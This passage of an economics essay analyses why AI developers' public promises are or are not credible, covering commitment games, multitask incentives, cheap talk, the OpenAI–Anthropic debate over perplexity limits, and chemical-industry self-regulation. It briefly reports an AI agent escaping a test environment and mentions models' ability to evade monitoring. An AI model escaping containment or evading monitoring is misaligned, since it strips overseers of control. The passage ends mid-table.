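Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, offer probably the most useful way to think about the dispute. They argue that when followers are free to ignore the evidence, a commitment has value for the leader only if information about the leader's action has value for the follower. In Bagwell's equilibrium, this information has no value because the follower already knows what the leader will do. It becomes valuable if the follower has any doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs.

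They consider it harsh to assume complete certainty about someone else's unobserved behaviour, and the assumption seems especially harsh for AI developers, whose motives outsiders dispute. So Bagwell's result probably does not mean that imperfectly observed promises are worthless. It does show that outsiders' scrutiny depends on their having some doubt about how a company will behave. A company gets little reward for behaving well if its supporters never question it and its opponents never believe it.

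Followers may also have to pay for information. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), John Morgan and Felix Várdy show that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the leader's action were invisible. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) explains why this happens when two rivals compete for a prize. The leader has a single best level of effort. The follower can work out what it is, so has no reason to pay to see it. The leader knows the follower won't look, and therefore chooses the same effort as if both had moved at once.

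The follower does have a reason to look if looking shows the result of the effort. Results depend partly on luck, so nobody can work them out in advance. Morgan and Várdy find that commitment then keeps its full value if looking is easy enough. They contrast a lobbying campaign, where a rival may discover how much a pressure group has spent but not whether it worked, with a long jump competition, where everyone can see how far the first athlete jumped.

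The comparison suggests that an AI developer would attract more scrutiny by publishing a model's safety test results than by publishing the staff hours it spent on testing, because readers could guess the hours fairly well but not the results. Publishing results does not help with a commitment to broad benefit, because no one can measure broad benefit the way they can measure a jump.

A leader can also adjust the commitment itself to allow for misunderstanding. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) considers followers who see only a limited number of examples of the leader's behaviour. In most games where the two sides' interests are not directly opposed, even a tiny amount of uncertainty spoils the commitment that would be ideal under perfect observation. The leader can instead choose a slightly different commitment, so that a follower who misjudges it a little still responds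 as the leader wants. A developer could similarly do somewhat more than the minimum that would satisfy outsiders. The paper also finds that leaders in these games gain very little by misrepresenting their commitments.

### What happened in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The game had the same structure as the one above, with payoffs in German marks. A leader who committed earned 4.80 if the follower went along and 1.60 if not. A leader who did not commit earned 6.40 or 3.20. Students kept the same role but faced a new opponent in every round.

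To create errors, the researchers had the leader write down a choice, put it in an envelope, and draw a chip from an urn of 100 numbered chips. In one group, one of the chips meant that the experimenters wrote the wrong choice on the outside of the envelope, and in two other groups, ten of the chips did. The follower read the outside, decided how to respond, and only then opened the envelope to see the leader's actual choice.

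| Chance of a wrong signal | Rounds | Leaders | Committed in first round | Committed in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 1 per cent | 5 | 20 | 13 | 19 |
| 10 per cent | 5 | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 per cent | 10 | 11 | 3 | 9 |

In the first round, a 10 per cent chance of error in the signal discouraged leaders from committing, as Bagwell's theory implies. With experience, most leaders learned to commit. Huck and Müller attribute this to the followers, who mostly believed the signal, so leaders learned that committing was worthwhile. After a signal that the leader had committed, followers refused to go along in only 16 of 212 cases.

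The group with no errors ended with fewer committed leaders than the group with 1 per cent errors, which seems odd. Huck and Müller suspect the students were bored, since they had understood the game by the second round and some appeared to change their choices just for variety.

Morgan and Várdy (2004) ran experiments in which followers had to pay to see the leader's choice. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, commitment kept its value when looking was cheap and lost it when looking was expensive. In the theory for definite choices, by contrast, any cost at all destroys the value of commitment. In *Noisy leadership* (2002), Müller, Spiegel and Güth varied the chance that followers saw the leader's choice at all. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see it, but they did not fully exploit their advantage.

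These experiments are good evidence that small errors do not destroy commitment among people who can learn from experience, but weaker evidence about promises by AI companies. The followers in Huck and Müller's experiment knew the exact error rate and learned the truth after every round, whereas outsiders may never learn whether a company kept its word. The noisiest signals in the experiment were still 90 per cent accurate, so their detection rate exceeded their false-alarm rate by 0.8. In the detection model, the gap for broad benefit is only 0.1. With the experiment's payoffs, that gap would be far too small to make committing worthwhile, even if followers believed every signal.

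Having only two choices may also have made the game unusually easy. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition* (Hildenbrand, 2010), a survey of experiments on competition between two firms, notes that when there are errors in observation, the theory of commitment predicts behaviour almost perfectly if each player has two options, but much less well if each has 20. The theory did similarly badly in experiments with many options and no errors in observation, so such errors cannot be the whole explanation.

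### What the detection model leaves out

Staff can also punish a company for breaking a promise. Some may have joined because of the promise, and they usually know much more than outsiders about whether the company is keeping it. Recruitment was one of Sutskever's reasons for sharing OpenAI's early research. If breaking the promise of broad benefit would cost the company at least 0.75 per period in resignations and lost recruits, the company would keep the promise at a cost of 3. This protection is weaker when staff own shares that would gain value from a breach, or when they believe that whatever helps the company also helps humanity.

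The model also treats outsiders as a single judge who knows what would count as a breach. In practice they disagree, for example about how often a chatbot should refuse requests, so a company that satisfies one group may seem to another to have broken its word. People who would trust or condemn the company whatever it does have equal detection and false-alarm rates, so they give it no incentive to keep its word. If half the value of outsiders' trust came from unconditional supporters, the highest cost the company would bear for broad benefit would fall from 2.4 to 1.2.

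Competition can raise the cost of a promise after a company has made it. A developer that publishes its methods while its rivals keep theirs secret helps them and gets nothing in return, so c rises as the rivals become stronger. This may be why even a promise that outsiders can easily check does not always last. Sutskever gave competition as one reason why OpenAI left so much out of its GPT-4 report. This is consistent with the model, in which a company will break even the promise to publish if keeping it costs more than 8.9.

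A company that fears being overtaken may also care less about the future. If δ fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the highest bearable cost would fall to 4.8 for open publication and 0.8 for broad benefit. Competition can have the opposite effect if customers can easily switch to a developer they trust more, because a good reputation is then worth more. Developers could also limit the cost by all making the same promise, so that none falls behind by keeping it. But each would need to know whether the others were keeping theirs, and much of what a developer does in private is as hidden from its competitors as from the public.

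## What happens when only part of a promise can be measured

If outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping a promise, they could hold it to the part they can measure. For instance, they can count the safety reports a developer publishes, but they cannot measure how much care it takes over its safety work. The number of reports is then a stand-in measure, a countable substitute for a goal nobody can measure directly. OpenAI's former cap on investors' profits was also a stand-in measure, in that case for broad benefit.

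If a company can divide its effort between several tasks, better evidence about one of them can make the overall result worse. This differs from the detection model, where the company only chooses whether to keep or break its promise, and better evidence always gives it more reason to keep it.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). One example is the dispute over paying teachers for their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents fear that teachers will neglect what the tests do not measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work willingly, so a bonus affects which tasks they work on as well as how hard they work.

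Suppose a developer willingly puts 10 units of effort into safety, with 5 going to published reports and 5 to work that outsiders cannot measure, such as investigating odd results in its own tests. The public needs both, since a report is worth little without the work behind it. Let the public value be the square root of the product of the two efforts, which is √(5 × 5) = 5.

Now suppose that outsiders reward the company for its reports alone, with good press or lenient regulation. If the company finds both tasks equally burdensome, it gains from every unit of effort it moves from unmeasured work to reports, however small the reward. It therefore spends all 10 units on reports and none on the rest, and the public value falls to √(10 × 0) = 0. But its output of reports has doubled, so anyone who relied on the count would think the company had become safer.

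In a case like this, Holmström and Milgrom conclude that it is best not to reward the measured task at all. They use the result to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they could easily count some of their workers' output.

The result depends on the two efforts being perfect substitutes, which means that the company cares only about their total. To relax this assumption, let x be the company's extra effort on reports, above the original 5, and y the change in its unmeasured work. The company earns r for each unit of effort on reports, and departing from its preferred split costs it ½x² + ½y² − gxy. The number g, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. Unless g is at one of those extremes, the company does best by choosing:

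x = r / (1 − g²) and y = gx

Each extra unit of effort on reports therefore changes the unmeasured work by g units. If g is −1, the company cares only about the total and abandons unmeasured work. The table gives the public value for two sizes of reward; with no reward, the value is 5. The company can now also increase its total effort.

| Effect of extra effort on reports | Public value, small reward (r = 1.5) | Public value, large reward (r = 6) |
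|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (g = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Each unit displaces half a unit of unmeasured work (g = −0.5) | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| No effect on unmeasured work (g = 0) | 5.7 | 7.4 |
| Each unit adds half a unit of unmeasured work (g = 0.5) | 6.5 | 10.8 |

When reporting and the unmeasured work are partial substitutes, a small reward for reports helps slightly but a large one does harm. When they are complements, so that doing more of one makes the other easier, rewarding reports improves the unmeasured work too. Outsiders would therefore do better to reward reports that a company cannot write without doing the work. Test results are an example, because a developer cannot honestly publish them without running the test, whereas it could publish a general account of its approach to safety without running any.

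Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the work that is easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A developer could similarly give its safety researchers a fixed budget regardless of how much they publish. This helps only if the company does not cut the budget when reports become more valuable to it, and outsiders would struggle to check that.

### Raising a score without serving the goal

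A measure can also mislead when there is only one task. George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) considers a worker who learns, after signing a contract, how much their effort will raise the measure and how much it will help the employer. Baker shows that a measure can rise and fall with the goal and still be a poor basis for pay, because the effort that raises the measure may not serve the goal.

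Suppose a developer faces two situations equally often, and only the developer knows which it is in. In the first, a unit of effort prevents one unit of harm and raises the developer's safety score by one point. In the second, a unit of effort prevents no harm but raises the score by two points, perhaps because the developer can train its model on questions that resemble the test. Effort e costs the developer e²/2 in either situation.

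If outsiders pay 1 per point, the developer puts in one unit of effort when effort is useful, which produces a net gain of 0.5. When effort is useless, the developer puts in two units, which produces a loss of 2. The average is a loss of 0.75. In Baker's model, the best payment per point is the average product of effort's effects on the goal and on the score, divided by the average square of its effect on the score. Here that is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. Paying 0.2 per point yields an average gain of 0.05, a fifth of the 0.25 possible if outsiders could pay directly for prevented harm.

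Past data may not reveal this problem. Before anyone paid the developer for points, it had no reason to train its model for the test, so the model's score may have tracked safety well. Writing about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart similarly observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

### Combining a measure with someone's judgement

Employers rarely rely on numbers alone. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, by Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy (1994), considers a worker whose contribution the employer can observe but a court cannot verify. The employer can base part of the worker's pay on a countable measure, which a court will enforce, and part on its own judgement, through a bonus. The bonus can correct for what the measure misses, but the employer is tempted to call good work poor and keep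 the money.

Suppose the bonus is 10 and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If the employer judges honestly, workers keep trusting the bonus, and the employer earns 3 more per year than with the countable measure alone. An extra 3 per year for ever is worth 30 today, more than the bonus, so the employer pays it. Now suppose a better measure becomes available and cuts that advantage to 0.8 per year, which is worth only 8 today. The employer would then keep the 10, and workers who foresee this will stop working for the bonus. Improving a countable measure can therefore ruin a system of judgement that worked well. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also find cases where neither method is worth using alone but a combination is.

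Whoever judges an AI developer may have a stake in the verdict. An auditor paid by the developer may not want to lose a client, and a developer that assesses its own safety thresholds has an interest in the answer. Outsiders can rely more on a judge who has no such stake and would lose a valuable reputation by being dishonest.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a stand-in measure for the whole industry. Language models first learn through pretraining, in which they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Perplexity measures how well they predict text they have not seen, and lower is better. If a model gives a probability of one half to every token that actually comes next, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they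 also call pretraining loss.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity could be used to compare developers and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). He also published OpenAI's scores and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

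The scores cover 13 models, all tested on a fixed set of data from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be.

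Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which they called OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

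Altman and Brockman argued that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause came at "a real competitive cost". The same problem appears in the detection model, where a promise puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when rivals do not make it.

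A perplexity limit would give outsiders a criterion fixed in advance, which the promise of broad benefit lacks. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it. In a commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since an agreed number would constrain companies, but nobody has agreed on one yet.

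### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

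Loss does not reflect what a model learns in the next stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for doing well on scientific problems, programming tasks and other work. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

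Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure. Developers usually want a good score, but under a limit they would want a bad one, and they could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making it less capable. Kaplan thought they would give up almost nothing by doing this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero.

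An auditor would easily spot that trick, but other changes are more ambiguous. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or changes how it divides text into tokens. The company might have good technical reasons for either change.

Even honest scores can be hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 16. If one treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, although its prediction is no better. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily create a shared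 set of test data.

Kaplan's third objection closely resembles the multitask model. He argues that if a rule restricts only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people did not intend. A limit on perplexity could therefore encourage the riskier kind of training. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents.

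He suggested tracking three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. A developer can calculate loss from a model's predictions, whereas estimating how much AI speeds up research requires judging how fast the research would have gone without it.

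### Would a limit on pretraining slow AI down?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers can make up for weaker pretraining with more reinforcement learning. If they can, a limit on perplexity will mostly redirect their effort to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning instead needs ever stronger pretrained models, the limit will slow both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

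OpenAI's record suggests that developers can substitute one stage of training for another to a large extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the industry's turn to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before they answer.

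Pachocki would answer that new and surprising capabilities come mainly from better pretraining, and OpenAI's scores have improved rapidly since GPT-5.3. Larsen and colleagues are unsure how much further reinforcement learning can go without better pretrained models, but they think it plausible that existing ones are already good enough to produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. If they are right, that AI could probably build more capable systems that stay within the perplexity limit, so the limit could fail when it matters most.

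A limit might also become harder to keep over time. Unless it also covers research into training methods, developers will keep discovering better methods that they are not allowed to use fully. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that then broke the limit could make very quick gains. In the detection model, developers would give up more every month by keeping the promise.

Governments have often used the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which models their rules should cover, but this older stand-in measure has already run into trouble. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that such efforts largely assume that more advanced AI will come from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. On the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models it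 released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models advanced the state of the art. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so a rule that relied on that threshold alone could miss some of the most capable models.

### When judgement is the better guide

Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the rule. They also consider perplexity harder to game than a safety case (a developer's written argument that its model is safe) because it at least involves a concrete number. That is a strong reason not to let developers judge themselves, but a weaker reason to reject independent judgement. An outside evaluator who had used both models could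 have seen that o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5, whatever their losses.

Such an evaluator would make mistakes, but mistakes unrelated to how the developer divides its effort do less damage than a biased measure. In the reports example, an evaluator who assesses all of the developer's safety work and is often wrong still gives the developer a weak incentive to do both tasks, while a perfectly accurate count of reports gives it a strong incentive to do only one.

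A verifiable measure is likely to be a worse guide than an unverifiable judgement when a company can easily shift effort away from unmeasured work, the goal depends heavily on that work, and the score has serious consequences. This holds only if the judge is well informed and has no stake in the verdict. If the only available judge is the company itself, or someone who depends on it for money or access, even a crude number may be safer.

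Developers could also use perplexity to decide when outsiders should examine a model, and leave the verdict to them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for testing, auditing and "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" in the second of two essays on slowing AI development. Evaluators inside a company could see whether it had deliberately made its loss look worse, and what its models had learned since pretraining. A developer might still game the score to avoid an examination, so the evaluators would also need to examine some models whose scores would not trigger one.

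## Why companies make vague promises, and how such promises fared in other industries

An outside evaluator can judge whether a company kept a promise only if the promise is reasonably clear. Companies choose the wording themselves, and they often choose words that commit them to little. An obvious explanation is that a vague promise is harder to break. Speakers can also be vague because nobody would believe anything more exact.

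### Why talk gets vaguer as interests diverge

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk if the sender faces no penalty for sending a false one.

A promise fits this model insofar as it conveys information about a company's intentions to outsiders. Suppose a developer knows how much it is willing to sacrifice for the public good, on a scale from 0 to 100, and outsiders consider every value equally likely. Outsiders want to trust the developer exactly as much as it deserves, so they would give a developer at 60 on the scale 60 points of trust. The developer always wants 10 more points of trust than it deserves.

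If outsiders believed exact numbers, a developer at 60 would claim to be at 70. Outsiders would learn to subtract 10, developers would add another 10, and the numbers would soon mean nothing. Rougher statements can stay credible. Suppose developers say only whether they are below or above 30. Outsiders give 15 points of trust to those who say "below" and 65 to those who say "above", which are the averages of the two ranges. A developer at exactly 30 wants 40 points, which is 25 away from both, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. Every other developer gets closer to the trust it wants by telling the truth.

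Sobel and Crawford proved that communication in their model always takes this form, with the sender reporting only a range that contains the truth. The ranges become fewer as interests diverge. In this example, there can be as many as seven if the developer wants 1 point more than it deserves, three if it wants 5 more, and two if it wants 10 more. If it wants 25 more, there is only one range, and outsiders learn nothing from the developer's statements.

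The highest range is also the widest, so the most impressive claims are the least exact. When the developer wants 5 extra points, the three ranges run from 0 to about 13, from 13 to 47, and from 47 to 100. The ranges widen because a developer near a boundary would like outsiders to think better of it, and it will claim the lower range only if the higher one would earn it far more trust than it wants.

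Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a sender can reveal everything to a receiver who wants the same thing, but that messages convey nothing when the two have directly opposed interests. So a critic who persuades a developer to replace a vague promise with an exact one may gain little if outsiders still cannot catch a false statement.

### When silence should count as bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed the opposite of cheap talk, a case in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two cases as the ends of a continuum.

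When lying is impossible, staying silent should not help a company. Suppose the safety practices of six developers deserve scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The developer with a 5 publishes its score, because any doubt could only make it look worse. Silence now means a score of 4 at most, so the developer with a 4 publishes too. The same reasoning applies to each developer down to the one with a 0, which gains nothing by publishing, but outsiders can work out its score from its silence. Vague statements should not help either. If a developer says that it scored "at least 2", outsiders should conclude that it scored exactly 2, because with a higher score it would have said "at least 3".

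If AI developers faced such an audience, they would gain nothing by being vague, because outsiders would assume the worst about anything left unsaid. But this argument assumes that companies' statements are true. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) suggest that this may be a fair assumption for the filings in which American companies report major events, but not for managers' earnings forecasts, because managers who mislead investors with a forecast may face little penalty. A promise to benefit humanity resembles a forecast, since outsiders have nothing to verify on the day the company makes it.

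Outsiders must also know that the company has the information. A developer that publishes no results from testing whether its model could help someone build a weapon may be hiding a bad result, or may never have run the test. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) notes that even a regulator may find it prohibitively hard to tell which is true. A developer may therefore prefer not to run the test.

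Disclosure must also have no downside, and everyone must agree on which news is bad. Neither condition holds for much of what AI developers know. A careful developer may stay silent about a dangerous capability because publishing the details would help criminals or competitors. And when people disagree about how often a chatbot should refuse requests, they won't all assume the same worst case if a developer doesn't disclose its refusal rate.

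### What listeners make of vague statements

The argument also assumes that listeners are sceptical enough, which is easier to test. Deversi and colleagues recruited 158 people in Munich to play 15 rounds of a game. In each round, a sender privately learned a number from 0 to 5 and a receiver had to guess it. Senders earned more if the guess was high, and receivers earned more if it was accurate. Senders could not lie, but in one version they could name any range that contained their number, or say nothing. In the other, they had to give the exact number or say nothing.

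Senders who could be vague behaved much as the theory predicts. Those with a 3 most often said "3 to 5", and those with a 4 said "4 to 5". A sceptical receiver guesses the bottom of such a range, while a naive one guesses the middle. The researchers classed 43 per cent of all receivers as naive. After a vague message or silence, receivers guessed on average that the number was a quarter of the way up the possible range, when it was on average 13 per cent of the way up.

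When senders had to be exact, those with low numbers mostly stayed silent. Senders disclosed something 52 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent when they could be vague, and receivers overestimated the numbers of those who disclosed nothing. Even so, naive receivers made smaller errors than when senders could be vague, by about a quarter of a point on average. Across all receivers, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. It was significant in the 70 per cent of rounds in which the sender played as the theory predicts, and the researchers consider those rounds a better guide to how firms behave.

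Deversi and colleagues see a case for requiring companies to be exact in any voluntary statement, which is less intrusive than forcing them to make one. Stiftung Warentest, a German organisation that tests consumer products, for example, lets a manufacturer advertise a rating such as "very good" only if it also gives the exact mark.

Receivers became more sceptical with practice. In the version with vague messages, their average guess fell from 32 per cent of the way up the range in the first five rounds to 19 per cent in the last five, which was still too high. But like the followers in Huck and Müller's experiment, they learned the truth after every round, which readers of an AI developer's promises seldom do.

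*Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010) reports an experiment in which players could lie as well as be vague. At Tilburg University, 96 people played 21 rounds in changing pairs. A leader and a follower each decided whether to contribute to a joint project, and only the leader knew whether its value was low, intermediate or high. Contributing was a waste if the value was low, but if it was high, each player gained by contributing, whatever the other did.

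When the value was intermediate, the leader had a reason to hide it. Each player earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did. But if only the leader contributed, the follower earned 100 and the leader 30. The follower saw the leader's contribution and message before choosing, so a leader who contributed and admitted that the value was intermediate revealed that the follower could earn 10 more points by not contributing.

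When the true value was intermediate, leaders who had to name a single value lied more than 70 per cent of the time. In 43 per cent of cases, they contributed while claiming that the value was high. Leaders who could also send vague messages did this in 18 per cent of cases. In 30 per cent, they instead said that the value was "intermediate or high" or sent a blank message. When the value was high, they usually said so plainly, so a vague message was a sign that it was not.

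Most followers did not treat the vague message as a warning. When a leader contributed and said "intermediate or high", the value was high only 7 per cent of the time. Followers would have earned more on average by holding back, yet 71 per cent of them contributed. These percentages are rough, because leaders combined this message with a contribution in only about 15 of 336 games. In the version that allowed only exact messages, far fewer followers, a third, contributed when the leader contributed and admitted that the value was intermediate.

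Vagueness did no measurable harm. Pairs earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum when leaders could be vague and 85.7 per cent when they had to be exact, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main effect of requiring exact statements was more lies, because leaders faced no penalty for lying. The rule in the Munich experiment helped naive receivers partly because the software made lying impossible. A similar rule for AI developers would need some other safeguard against lying, such as an auditor who checks their figures.

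Speakers can also use vagueness to communicate with one audience without giving another evidence against them. In *What happens in vagueness*, players who wanted an accomplice to help them take money from a third person wrote vaguer messages when a "cop" was watching, and usually still persuaded the accomplice. Similarly, a company's staff and investors may understand what a vague promise means in practice even if a court could not establish its meaning. The risk of being sued gives companies another reason to avoid exact wording.

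### The honest case for a flexible promise

A company may also be vague because it does not know what the future will require. The power plant in Hart's example could not have known to name ash in its contract. AI changes much faster than coal, so a developer that promises to run a particular safety test may find a year later that the test is useless. Deversi and colleagues add that an organisation may use vague words to convey real uncertainty, and that an exact figure would make its audience too confident.

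A precise promise can also bind a company to do the wrong thing. Suppose a developer promises to publish every serious flaw in its models within 30 days of finding it. In nine cases out of ten, publication does 10 units of good, because users and researchers can respond to the flaw. In the tenth, criminals exploit the flaw before anyone can fix it, and publication does 50 units of harm. Always keeping the promise produces an average benefit of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units per flaw.

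Now suppose the developer promises to publish flaws only "when appropriate". It can then withhold the dangerous flaw, but it can also withhold flaws that are merely embarrassing. If it publishes a share f of the flaws that are safe to publish, the average benefit is 9f, which is better than 4 if f is above 44 per cent. A flexible promise is therefore better for the public only if the developer is fairly conscientious. But outsiders see only the flaws that the developer publishes, so they cannot calculate f.

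The developer could get most of the benefit of both promises by keeping the 30-day rule and letting an independent body grant exceptions. If that body judged well, the average benefit would approach 9. Outsiders could count the exceptions without learning what the flaws were, and ask questions if the number seemed suspiciously high. So the need for flexibility is a good reason not to fix every action in advance, but a weaker reason to let the company alone decide when the promise applies.

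### The Business Roundtable's promise to all stakeholders

In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement that closely resembled a promise of broad benefit. Its signatories committed themselves to all their stakeholders, including customers, employees, suppliers and local communities as well as shareholders.

The statement contained no figures, dates or guidance on what a company should do when its stakeholders' interests conflict, as when higher wages would mean higher prices. A company could justify almost any decision by naming a group that gained from it. It was also unclear whom the promise bound. Chief executives signed it, but they answer to their boards of directors, and a board that had never adopted the statement could reasonably say that it had promised nothing.

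### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The American chemical industry made more detailed promises. Its reputation collapsed in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

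*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Its six codes set out more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and the chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside had to verify it. One board member of the industry association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

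King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with those they would expect for its size and branch of the industry.

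Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference disappeared in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies, so King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They are more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

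The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after Responsible Care began. Non-members accounted for the acceleration, while members improved no faster than before. A trade association that published only the industry's total could have presented the programme as a success.

King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. Once they all subscribe to the same code, a careless company looks much like a careful one and can point to its membership after an accident. The results have other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members, or improved in ways the data do not cover, such as how they dealt with suppliers.

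In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modernised management system had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. According to Quality Digest, only 25 per cent of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements by 2002, down from 87 per cent in the late 1980s. Even members that kept every promise were therefore doing little more than the law required by then.

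From 2005, members had to be certified by an outside auditor. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members' plants with others before and after this change, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Certification may still have helped, since accidents are rare and a modest improvement would be hard to detect. But certifying that a company has a sound management system does not show that its plants are safer.

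### Emissions targets that disappeared

Many companies have set targets for their greenhouse gas emissions that are far more precise than anything in Responsible Care, such as emitting 25 per cent less in 2020 than in 2010. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined what happened when such targets fell due. They studied 1,041 companies that had reported a 2020 target to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data from businesses. They kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of either a company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought.

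| Outcome by 2021 | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome made the news |
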